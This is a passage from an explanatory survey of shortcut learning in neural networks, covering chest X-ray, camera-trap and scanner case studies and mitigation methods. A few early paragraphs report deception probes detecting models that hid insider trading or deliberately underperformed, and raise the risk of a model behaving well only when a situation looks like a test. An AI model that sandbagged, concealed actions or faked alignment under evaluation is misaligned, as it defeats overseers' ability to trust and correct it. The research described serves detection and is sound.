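Probes for deception face a similar problem, since researchers usually train them on lies they told the model to tell. These probes can still transfer well to other lies. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on simple contrasts between honesty and dishonesty. The probes also detected most of the deceptive answers when a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test. This suggests that the simple lies and the more realistic ones share a good deal of internal structure, but a different kind of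 deception might not share it.

A misalignment direction found in a model trained on one kind of data may not apply to models trained on another. Earlier work had found nearly the same internal direction in models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice, which suggested a single direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues compared directions from bad advice and insecure code using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In one model, the directions from bad medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, while those from bad medical advice and insecure code had an average of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

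The datasets in the earlier work covered different subjects, but all used an advice format. In another model, the direction from medical advice had a similarity of only 0.46 to the direction from the same advice written as code. The direction that had seemed general was therefore partly specific to the advice format, which comparing only advice datasets could not have shown.

### Whether pretraining supplies the missing variation

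One could object that a language model's pretraining text already contains the missing variation, since it includes true and false claims about inventors, discussions of privacy, and bad reviews of beautiful restaurants. Fine-tuning data might therefore not need to separate these features again.

Several results support the objection. The models fine-tuned on the filtered restaurant reviews did not follow the ambiance rule on most counter-examples. When Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same inference dataset, BERT scored 52.4% on HANS and RoBERTa scored 74.5%. The two models have nearly the same design, but RoBERTa had much more pretraining. Bakman and colleagues found that a few examples of good answers in the prompt greatly reduced the misalignment caused by fine-tuning, so the models could still draw the distinctions they had stopped applying.

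But more pretraining does not help with every cue. Ravuru and Srivastava also trained RoBERTa and BERT to detect toxic comments, where mentions of groups such as religious minorities correlate with toxicity. On the worst-performing combination of group and label, RoBERTa scored 55.7% and BERT 59.0%. Internet text contains many counterexamples to the idea that shared words imply shared meaning, but it may well repeat the association between certain groups and abuse.

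Tülu 3 is a stronger counter-example because it started from Llama 3.1, which had extensive pretraining on varied data, yet about 250 one-sided examples still trained it to deny true facts. Claude Haiku 4.5 could evidently add 5 and 8, since it gave the sum as 13 while rejecting that answer. In such cases the model has the relevant information, but post-training has made its behaviour depend on something else in the prompt.

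Pretraining can therefore teach a model to recognise a defining feature without teaching it whether the developer wants it to use that feature. A model may know the difference between research data and private data but still have to infer whether "keep the data" applies to both. Pretraining may even favour broader generalisation. People who deliberately supply insecure code without warning are often malicious in other ways, so a model that has learned this association has some reason to generalise from insecure code to a malicious character.

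One proposal is to broaden alignment training by adding scenarios about rare but important decisions, such as whether to evade human control. Varying the decisions would teach the model which principle should guide it, and varying the settings, lengths and details would teach it what to ignore. The results on Tülu 3 and on private data support this idea for simple behaviours, if the developer knows which variation is missing.

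Scenarios about high-stakes decisions would have to be artificial, which could introduce a new spurious feature. If every scenario about evading control looks invented, the model could earn full reward by behaving well only when a situation looks like a test. Adding more scenarios of the same kind would not correct this. The developer would need scenarios that the model cannot distinguish from real use, and these become harder to create as models get better at recognising tests.

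## Deployed systems and data gathered in the field

In data from hospitals, forests and laboratories, nobody knows in advance which features are spurious, as they do when researchers plant those features in images. People usually first notice a shortcut when a model does worse at a new site. Finding the cause is harder than noticing the drop, because the new site differs from the old one in many ways at once. Most published cases concern research models tested on real records, not products in use.

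### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They used X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana only for testing. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

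| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In the last row, the model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test set but much less on each hospital separately. This happened because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones. At those rates, about 92% of the pooled cases come from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the pooled non-cases from NIH. If we pair each case with each non-case, a rule that ranks X-rays only by hospital therefore orders about 73% of the pairs correctly and 2% wrongly, and ties on the other 25%. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 for this rule.

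The pooled model's score fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana because part of the 0.931 came from telling the two training hospitals apart, which did not help there. Pooling the data does not seem to have hurt, since 0.815 is higher than the same model scored within either training hospital and higher than either single-hospital model scored in Indiana.

To test whether networks exploit such a difference, the researchers built five training sets. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied.

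| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, both hospitals pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as on X-rays from its training hospitals. When the rates were unequal, it scored higher on X-rays from its training hospitals but did no better, and probably worse, in Indiana. The drop in Indiana is uncertain because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays there showed pneumonia, which gives each Indiana score a margin of error of almost 0.1 in either direction.

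A network can only use the hospital as a shortcut if it can tell which hospital an X-ray came from. A separate network correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH X-rays, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones and 95.6% of the Indiana ones. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the token would not have helped much, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

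Using data from only one hospital does not remove the problem either, because a single hospital can contain more than one environment. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

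The direction of the X-ray beam may be another spurious feature. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) trained a classifier to be unaffected by whether the beam passed through the patient from the front or from the back. This classifier did better at outside hospitals than one with standard training, which suggests that the standard one had been relying on the beam's direction.

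### COVID-19 cases from one source, healthy lungs from another

In 2020 many groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Their training sets often took all the positive images from one collection and all the negative images from another, so every systematic difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a set with 408 positive images from websites and figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Networks trained on this set did very well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

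The researchers also tried the reverse, training on the Spanish images. They expected fewer shortcuts because both classes came from one region, but the networks again did well on held-out images and badly on the other dataset. Within the Spanish data, the negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two classes covered different periods.

To trace the cause, the researchers first used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers, image edges and the diaphragm. The researchers then trained networks to redraw negative X-rays so that they resembled positive ones, and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs in ways a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and altered the borders.

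Redrawn images show which features could separate the classes. To test how one of these features, the side markers, affected the classifiers' predictions, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image and changed nothing else. The negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold. Swapping random patches of the same size had a larger effect in at most about four of 1,000 swaps. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative image, where they tended to be in the positive ones, multiplied the odds by about 700. These two edits are the strongest evidence in the study, although each figure comes from a single example.

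Some of the performance that carried over to the other hospitals may also have come from shortcuts. Networks could recognise the patient's sex and the direction of the beam in new hospitals too, and patients' positioning differed between positive and negative images in similar ways in both datasets. A classifier could use any of these features and still pass an external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of disease, but they measured only the half that was lost and inferred how much of the rest came from shortcuts.

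*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites a systematic review that found a lack of clinically viable models one year into the pandemic. The paper gives shortcut learning as a major reason.

### Every dataset has a signature

Data from outside hospitals can also reveal its source. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a simple classifier to identify which of 12 well-known image collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. When they used only pictures of cars, from five collections, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so the collections differed in more than which objects they showed.

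Larger and more varied collections still have recognisable signatures. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with three huge collections gathered from the internet, and a modern network identified the right one for 84.7% of new pictures. People who tried the same task averaged about 45%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. When Liu and He split one collection at random into three fake "datasets", the network did no better than chance on new pictures. It had therefore learned real differences between the original collections, and had not just memorised its training pictures.

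A signature in the data does harm only once it predicts the label. In a study of knee X-rays led by Dartmouth Health, an American hospital system, networks predicted with surprising accuracy whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans, neither of which is visible in a knee. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, the networks had picked up on details such as the model of X-ray machine and its location. Similar tests could serve as a check on any medical dataset. If a network can predict something the image cannot show, the image must contain other features that correlate with the label, and the network may also be using such features to predict the diagnosis of interest.

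### Camera traps

Ecologists count animals with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when something moves. Every picture from one camera has nearly the same background, and some species visit only some of the cameras, so the background can predict the species. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a network on pictures from ten locations. It misclassified about 19% of pictures taken at those locations on other days and about 41% of pictures taken at new locations.

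This resembles the example of the cow on the beach, but the result does not establish that the background caused the errors. When the researchers cropped each picture to the animal, the error fell sharply, to about 8% at the known locations and 20% at the new ones, but it was still more than twice as high at the new locations. Crops still contain some scenery, but cameras also differ in height, angle and lighting, and an animal seen from an unfamiliar angle is harder to identify against any background.

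### Fingerprints of a single machine

Two studies from 2026 trace the signature to the instrument. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) compared scanners of the same model. This newer type of scanner sends laser pulses into the body and records the sound waves the tissue gives off in response. One machine had several broken sensors, which left streaks in its images. In another, every eighth sensor responded slightly too early.

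The researchers corrected these faults in software as well as they could, which made the images from the two machines used on patients much harder to tell apart by eye. A network still identified the machine perfectly. It did almost as well (AUC 0.98) when given only a square of tissue 3 millimetres wide, as long as it had the images for all the laser's wavelengths.

They then trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the legs, while varying how strongly the machine predicted the disease. They measured this with the phi coefficient $\varphi$. If both machines scanned equally many people, and half of all the people were ill, its size is

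$$|\varphi| = |p_1 - p_2|$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of ill people on each machine. A value of 0.5 means, for example, that 75% of the people scanned on one machine were ill and 25% of those on the other.

A network trained with a link of strength 0.5 between machine and disease did well only on test sets where the link was the same or stronger. Its AUC fell steadily as the researchers weakened and then reversed the link in the test data. A network trained with no link did equally well on all the test sets. When the link in training was at its maximum of 1, the network's predictions depended only on the machine. Error rates already differed between the two machines at a strength of 0.25, a split of 62.5% to 37.5%, which is a modest imbalance for a study that recruits at two clinics.

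The fingerprints occurred naturally, but the researchers created the correlation between machine and illness by choosing which patients to include. In the data as collected, about 55% of the people scanned on one machine were ill and 49% on the other, which makes $\varphi$ about 0.05. The study therefore shows that these fingerprints can mislead a diagnostic model, but not that they had misled an existing one. The two machines were also different versions of the same scanner model, so machines of the same version might be harder to tell apart.

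How easy the competing feature is to learn probably matters here too, as it did for colour and shape. Recognising the machine was trivial for the networks, but they reached an AUC of only about 0.77 for the disease. Bender and colleagues suspect that the same problem can arise with a single machine, because its sensors wear over time. If a clinic scans its healthy volunteers first and its patients a year later, sensor wear predicts the disease.

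The other study concerns X-ray diffraction, in which X-rays scatter off a crystal and form bright peaks, called Bragg reflections, that depend on its structure. Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University trained two networks to estimate the proportions of two crystal phases in a titanium alloy (Radar Digital, *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*, 2026). The first network had already been trained on ordinary photographs, and the second on both photographs and simulated diffraction patterns. Both were then trained on the same 250 experimental patterns and reached similar accuracy.

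Robustness tests and attention maps showed that the first network relied on background texture and pixel noise, and the second on the Bragg reflections. The two were nearly indistinguishable on ordinary test data, like the models that differed only in their random seed, but here the difference was known to come from what the networks had learned beforehand. Some of the same researchers had earlier simulated diffraction patterns for this alloy, as Yue, Mehdi and colleagues describe in *Exploring 2D X-Ray Diffraction Phase Fraction Analysis with Convolutional Neural Networks*. A simulation computes the peaks from the crystal's structure and leaves out the quirks of any particular detector, so a network trained on it has to use the peaks.

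Noise in training data can hurt a model's performance even when it doesn't serve as a shortcut. *Learning Lattice Parameters from Powder X-Ray Diffraction Data Using Invariants* (2026) trained models on simulated patterns to estimate the dimensions of a crystal's repeating unit. The researchers added random noise that imitated one collection of real measurements, and the models then did worse on a second collection with different noise. The added noise was random, so it could not have predicted the answer, but the models had trained on no other kind. Error on the second collection fell when the researchers mixed in noise from that collection, and also when they replaced the full pattern with a list of up to 30 peaks, which discards most of the background.

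### Checking the data before training

Whether a feature becomes a shortcut depends on its detectability and utility, in the terms of Bender and colleagues. These are close to the availability and predictivity that Hermann and colleagues varied. The scanner fingerprints were highly detectable throughout, but they biased the diagnosis only when the scanner also predicted the disease.

G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, estimates both quantities for a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) reports that the attributes with the highest risk in a collection of medical images were image height, image width and year of collection. In health records used to study stigmatising language by doctors, the riskiest attribute was clinical specialty, ahead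 of the patient's sex or race for several tasks.

Few people would have suspected image height first, so a systematic search has a clear advantage over guessing. The newspaper also describes a case with an obvious mechanism. A dataset may combine images from a cancer clinic and a general skin clinic. The cancer clinic's pictures often include a ruler because doctors there measure how tumours grow, but a person who photographs a mole with a phone will not include one.

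An audit of this kind covers only attributes that somebody has recorded. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) works from the pixels instead. It trains "detectives", networks that each respond to one property, such as sharpness, and tests whether each one can separate the COVID-19 images in a dataset from the others. If it can, that property is available as a shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain shortcuts based on properties for which there is no detective.

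### Telling a shortcut from other causes of a drop

Suppose that a model has already gone to a new hospital and done worse. Some measures fall even if the model works exactly as before. Zech and colleagues set the threshold of their Mount Sinai model so that it caught 95% of the pneumonia cases in each test set. At Mount Sinai, 48% of the X-rays it flagged really were labelled pneumonia. At the NIH, 1.4% were. This looks like a collapse, but the share of flagged images that are true cases depends on the prevalence $\pi$:

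$$\text{share} = \frac{0.95\,\pi}{0.95\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

Here $f$ is the share of healthy X-rays the model flags, which was about 57% at Mount Sinai. With the same $f$ and the NIH's prevalence of 1.2%, the formula gives 2.0%. Nearly all of the fall therefore comes from pneumonia being rarer, and a model with no shortcut would have shown it too.

AUC does not depend on prevalence in this way, but it does depend on how hard the patients are to diagnose. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed people too ill to go to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's showed outpatients. One way to account for such differences is to compare models on the same test set. The Mount Sinai model's AUC fell by 0.085 when it was tested on NIH data, but it was only 0.033 below the 0.750 reached by a model trained at the NIH. The NIH model's AUC fell by only 0.055 at Mount Sinai, but it was 0.107 below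 the local model's. This comparison is still imperfect because part of the local model's lead may come from local shortcuts.

Hospitals also label X-rays differently. At Mount Sinai, X-rays were labelled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than elsewhere. Labelling could also have explained the drop in performance that DeGrave and colleagues found, since their Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and an infected person can have normal-looking lungs. They relabelled the images so that only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive, and the drop remained. It also remained with much simpler models, so the network's size was not the cause.

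Ruling out alternatives in this way leaves a shortcut as the most likely explanation, but some unconsidered difference could always remain. A more direct test keeps the hospitals, patients and labels the same and changes only the suspected feature, as the marker swap did, or only its correlation with the label, as in the five training sets with different pneumonia rates. If performance follows the change, neither harder patients nor different labels can explain it. However, researchers need a particular feature to test, and maps of influential pixels only partly help them find one. A map shows which parts of an image influence the network's output, but not which properties of those parts matter. Sharpness and contrast are properties of the whole picture, including the lungs, so a network that used them could still produce a map that highlights medically relevant areas.

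Some shortcuts don't reduce a model's accuracy at new hospitals. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and many of the NIH X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung include one. Zech and colleagues point out that a network could learn to detect the tube. Since hospitals everywhere use such tubes, the network might score well at every new site but miss patients who have just arrived in the emergency department and haven't been treated. Exposing this shortcut would require testing on X-rays taken before treatment, not just on X-rays from more hospitals.

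## Methods for learning from one environment, and the outside information each needs

If the training data do not show which feature is the defining one, a method can find it only with information from elsewhere. That information may come from an obvious source, such as a few new labels, or from an unstated assumption about what networks learn first. Even minimax regret training relies on whoever writes the rules for editing levels, and adding tasks relies on whoever chooses them. The table lists other methods and what each relies on.

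| Method | Outside information | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Treat a first model's errors as counter-examples | An assumption that the first model relies on the spurious feature | The first model relies on the defining feature, or makes no errors |
| Form environments from records such as time or place | The records, and knowledge of how they relate to the label | The record itself helps predict the label, or the spurious correlation never varies with it |
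| Retrain the last layer | A small labelled set without the spurious correlation | The network has not encoded the defining feature |
| Train several classifiers that disagree | Unlabelled examples from the new setting, and a choice among the classifiers | None of the classifiers uses the defining feature |
| Generate images with new backgrounds | Knowledge that the background is irrelevant | The spurious feature is on the object itself |
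| Block a direction during fine-tuning | Labels for the unwanted concept, or an assumption that it dominates the fine-tuning | The blocked direction carries the intended lesson |
| Readjust spurious features in the new setting | A predictor known to be stable, and unlabelled examples | The predictor is not stable |

### The errors of a first model

A model that identifies cows by detecting grass will misclassify cows on sand, so its errors point to any counter-examples in the training data. *Just Train Twice* (2021) uses this idea in its simplest form. It trains a standard model, then trains a second model with extra weight on the training examples the first got wrong. *Learning from Failure* (2020) trains two networks side by side. The first uses a loss function that strengthens whatever it learns early, and the second focuses on the examples that are hard for the first.

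*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) introduces EIIL, which uses the first model to create environments. EIIL gives each training example a probability of belonging to each of two environments, then adjusts these probabilities to make the first model violate IRM's condition as much as possible. IRM, or another method that needs environment labels, then trains a new model using these environments. On Waterbirds, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, while average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.9%. A method that had the true group labels reached 84.6% worst-group accuracy.

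These methods find whichever feature the first model did not use, so they assume that the first model used the spurious one. In the noisy digits from the two-worlds example, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time and shape 75%. Suppose the first model follows colour, and the second round of training weights its errors so that they count as much in total as its correct answers. Colour now agrees with the label half the time and is useless, while shape still agrees 75% of the time, so the second model learns shape. If the first model had followed shape, the same step would have made shape useless, and the second model would have learned colour.

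Creager and colleagues showed this dependence by varying the share of digit labels they flipped at random. With more than 20% flipped, the first model relied on colour, and EIIL matched or beat IRM given the true environment labels. With fewer than 10% flipped, shape predicted the label better than colour did, so the standard model did well on its own and EIIL failed. When the researchers replaced the first model with a rule they had written to use colour, EIIL did well at every noise level, but in that version a person had specified which feature was spurious. On the recoloured digits, where colour was the defining feature, EIIL failed for the same reason.

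Simulations by Lin and colleagues fit this pattern. One feature agreed with the label at a constant rate, while the other's rate changed over time. The table shows four of their cases and the percentage accuracy for each in the worst of four test environments. The spurious feature's rates are averages over training and exclude some added noise.

| Invariant feature agrees | Spurious feature agrees | ERM | EIIL |
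|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 85 | 57.3 | 16.8 |
| 80 | 85 | 25.8 | 49.2 |
| 90 | 95 | 23.4 | 53.8 |
| 80 | 95 | 7.6 | 59.4 |

EIIL did harm in the first case, the only one of the four in which the invariant feature was the better predictor.

When the correlation is perfect, such as when every cow stands on grass, a first model that detects grass makes no errors for these methods to use. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) reports that several earlier methods, including Learning from Failure, cannot improve on ERM in that situation.

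A method can also use labelled counter-examples to choose its settings. Just Train Twice does not need group labels for its training data, but it chooses its settings using a small validation set that has them. Someone must therefore already know which feature is spurious and have examples that break the correlation.

### Records of time and place

Photographs often come with a date or a location, and medical images with the name of a machine. The method that Lin and colleagues propose, ZIN, uses such records to form environments. A function $\rho$ of the record $Z$ assigns each example to one of $K$ environments, or divides it between them. Given some features $\Phi$, ZIN compares a classifier $\omega$ shared by all environments with a separate classifier $\omega_k$ for each one:

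$$\text{penalty} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(\omega,\Phi) - R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\big]$$

Here $R_k$ is the error in environment $k$. Training adjusts $\rho$ to maximise the penalty, and adjusts the features and the shared classifier to keep both the penalty and the overall error small. If colour's relation to the label has changed over the years, splitting the data by year penalises the use of colour but not of shape.

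ZIN needs two conditions to find the invariant features $X_v$. Let $H(Y \mid X)$ be the uncertainty about the label that remains once $X$ is known. For every possible $\rho$,

$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$$

and for each spurious feature $X_s$ there must be some $\rho$ and some constant $C > 0$ with

$$H(Y \mid X_s) - H(Y \mid X_s, \rho(Z)) \ge C$$

The first condition means that the record adds no information about the label beyond what the invariant features provide. The second means that some way of splitting the data by the record shows each spurious feature to be unstable. Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient under some further assumptions. The conditions are also necessary, because ZIN can discard an invariant feature if the first fails and keep a spurious one if the second fails.

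The first condition rules out using the label itself as the record, and also assigning examples to environments one at a time, as EIIL does. The second condition cannot hold when the spurious correlation is perfect. If every cow stands on grass in every year and country, then grass leaves no uncertainty about the label for a record to reduce.

ZIN can work well where the correlation does vary. In one test, models were trained on houses built up to 1950 and used to predict the prices of newer ones. With the year of construction as the record, ZIN's worst squared error was 0.48, compared with 0.67 for ERM and 0.68 for IRM with one environment per decade.

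The choice of record matters greatly. In another test, models had to detect smiles in celebrity photographs, and smiling correlated with gender in the training data. ZIN did not have the gender labels, but it could use up to seven other annotations, such as "young" and "eyeglasses". Its worst-case accuracy was 47.6% with one annotation, the same as ERM's, and 67.3% with all seven. IRM reached 75.0% with gender as the environment label. One of the seven annotations was "high cheekbones", which may partly reveal a smile and so partly violate the first condition.

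In a third test, one of the records, climate, violated that condition. Models learned to classify land cover from satellite data outside Africa and were then tested in Africa. ZIN scored 66.1% with location as the record and 62.5% with climate, while ERM scored 58.3%. Lin and colleagues say ZIN scored lower with climate because climate helps predict what grows in a place.

### A few labelled counter-examples

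A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on ordinary pictures and on birds against a plain grey background (*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*). The table gives worst-group accuracy as a percentage.

| Training pictures whose background matches the bird | Ordinary backgrounds | Plain grey |
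|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

Even the network trained without counter-examples could classify the birds once the misleading backgrounds were removed. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore keep the trained network and replace only its last layer, which weighs the features and produces the answer. They fit the new layer by logistic regression on a small held-out set in which every combination of bird and background is equally common. Fitting the layer takes little computation, and using new examples works much better than reusing the training set.

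These networks had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have learned to recognise birds there rather than from Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images that stacked a handwritten 0 or 1, the spurious feature, above a second picture. When the digit always matched the label, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. A new last layer could still classify the lower picture well when it showed clothing or another digit, but not when it showed a car or a truck. When the digit matched the label 99% of the time, the new layer worked for all three kinds of picture.

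The method therefore failed when the correlation was perfect and the defining feature was much harder to learn than the spurious one. Its success with clothing also changes how to interpret the earlier experiment by Murali and colleagues, in which accuracy fell to chance after they blanked out the digit. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that a blank half can mislead a network because it looks more like a 1 than a 0. Blanking out the digit shows what a network relies on, but doesn't reveal everything it has encoded.

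Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, observe that networks sometimes discard important attributes towards the last layer, and a defining feature can be lost this way. They therefore fit the new classifier to features selected from all the layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) applied last-layer retraining to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the training set had a coloured calibration patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. For testing, the researchers pasted patches next to malignant lesions. Retraining the last layer of a small network raised worst-group accuracy from 37% to 71% but lowered average accuracy from 85% to 79%.

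The retrained model still responded to the patch. For each neuron, Le and colleagues measured the share of its responsive area that lay on the patch, and the average hardly changed, from 0.40 to 0.39. The new layer had combined the same features differently. Le and colleagues warn that the method would fail if a network had barely learned the defining feature, and that this is hard to notice because the shortcut keeps the overall score high.

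### Unlabelled examples from the new setting

Suppose the labelled pictures show only cows on grass and camels on sand, but we also have unlabelled pictures from the place where the model will be used, including some of cows on sand. The unlabelled pictures show that the animal and the ground can vary separately, but not which feature defines a cow. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses such pictures to train several classifiers that agree on the labelled pictures and disagree on the unlabelled ones.

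Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several output layers, or heads. The heads $f_1, f_2, \dots$ minimise

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i\neq j} I(f_i; f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i \mathcal{R}(f_i)$$

The first term is each head's error on the labelled pictures. The second is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled pictures, which is zero when the answers are independent. The third penalizes a head for giving nearly all the unlabelled pictures the same answer. Rewarding disagreement instead of independence would not work, because one head could use the same feature as another and reverse its answers on the unlabelled pictures.

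With two heads, one may end up classifying by animal and the other by ground, so someone must still choose between them. Lee and colleagues ask a person to label the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and a single label was sometimes enough. A person can also choose by checking which part of the picture each head responds to. In tests where the spurious feature matched the label perfectly, DivDis with four labels from the new setting outperformed two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

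The objective works best if the two features are unrelated in the unlabelled pictures. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) defines a spurious ratio, the share of examples on which the spurious rule and the correct rule agree. At a ratio of 0.5, with cows and camels equally common, a head that uses the animal and a head that uses the ground share no information, so the penalty in the second term is zero. At a ratio of 0.9 they share about 0.53 bits out of a possible 1, so the penalty pushes the heads away from the two features a person would want them to find.

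HappyFaces is a set of pictures for testing whether a method can learn one classifier for facial expression and another for the word written across the face. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every unsmiling face has "SAD". Some of the unlabelled pictures are mixed, with "SAD" on a smiling face or "HAPPY" on an unsmiling one. The proportion of mixed pictures varies, and the goal is to learn both classifiers from as few of them as possible. Both classifiers fit the labelled pictures, so those pictures do not determine which one the designer wants.

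*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to the game CoinRun. The agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without reward. An algorithm called ACE compared what the agent saw there with rewarded and unrewarded moments from training, and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to getting the coin and the other to reaching the right-hand end.

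A person could then look at one typical picture for each of the two candidate reward functions and choose the intended one. This choice supplies one bit of information. The agent trained further on the new levels with the chosen function as its reward. A "prudent" version trained without a human choice, using the average of both functions. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins.

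| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, sometimes jumping | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both reward functions | 65.42% |
| ACE, reward function chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The standard agent did little better than one that just moved right, so its 59.13% is not evidence that it was looking for coins. The ACE agent turned back for a coin in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. But ACE is proprietary, so other researchers cannot check how much knowledge of the game went into it. The ACE agents also had extra practice on the new kind of level, and Armstrong and colleagues do not report how well an agent with the same practice and the true reward would have done.

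Averaging the candidates is reasonable in CoinRun because an agent can get the coin and then go right. Averaging would not settle a choice between incompatible goals, such as picking up the red key first or the blue key first.

### Telling the model what to ignore

Someone who knows that backgrounds are irrelevant can create the missing pictures. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) use existing models to find and cut out the object in each picture. An image generator then paints four new backgrounds around it, which for Waterbirds were an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape and a forest. The network first learns to represent the same bird the same way whatever the background, then learns to classify.

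The new method reached 92.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 70.8% for ERM. Last-layer retraining had reached 92.3%, which is effectively equal given error margins of 0.3 and 0.4 points. On MetaShift, which tests cats and dogs in unfamiliar surroundings, the new method scored 81.7% and last-layer retraining 72.8%. Adding the generated pictures without matching different versions of the same bird gave 89.6% on Waterbirds, so the matching step also contributed to the result.

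The method uses several kinds of outside information. A person decides that the background is irrelevant and writes descriptions of new backgrounds, while the models that find the bird and generate the scenery learned to do so from other data. Yadav and colleagues also use group labels in training and validation. The method would do harm if the task were to name the habitat, and it would not remove a shortcut on the object itself, such as a ring on the bird's leg.

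Researchers can try to block an unwanted concept inside a language model. Casademunt and colleagues introduced one such method, concept ablation fine-tuning, in 2025. It uses labels to find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the concept, then removes that direction throughout fine-tuning. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) object that this method requires knowing the concept in advance and may remove information the model needs for its task.

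Their alternative, GRASP, looks for the direction in the changes that fine-tuning makes to the model's weights. Suppose every example of insecure code also reflects the character of a malicious programmer. The character pushes the weights in the same direction every time, while the many kinds of security flaw push them in different directions. The strongest single direction in the total change therefore probably corresponds to the character.

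GRASP has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model normally, using a method that adds a matrix of changes to each of many weight matrices.
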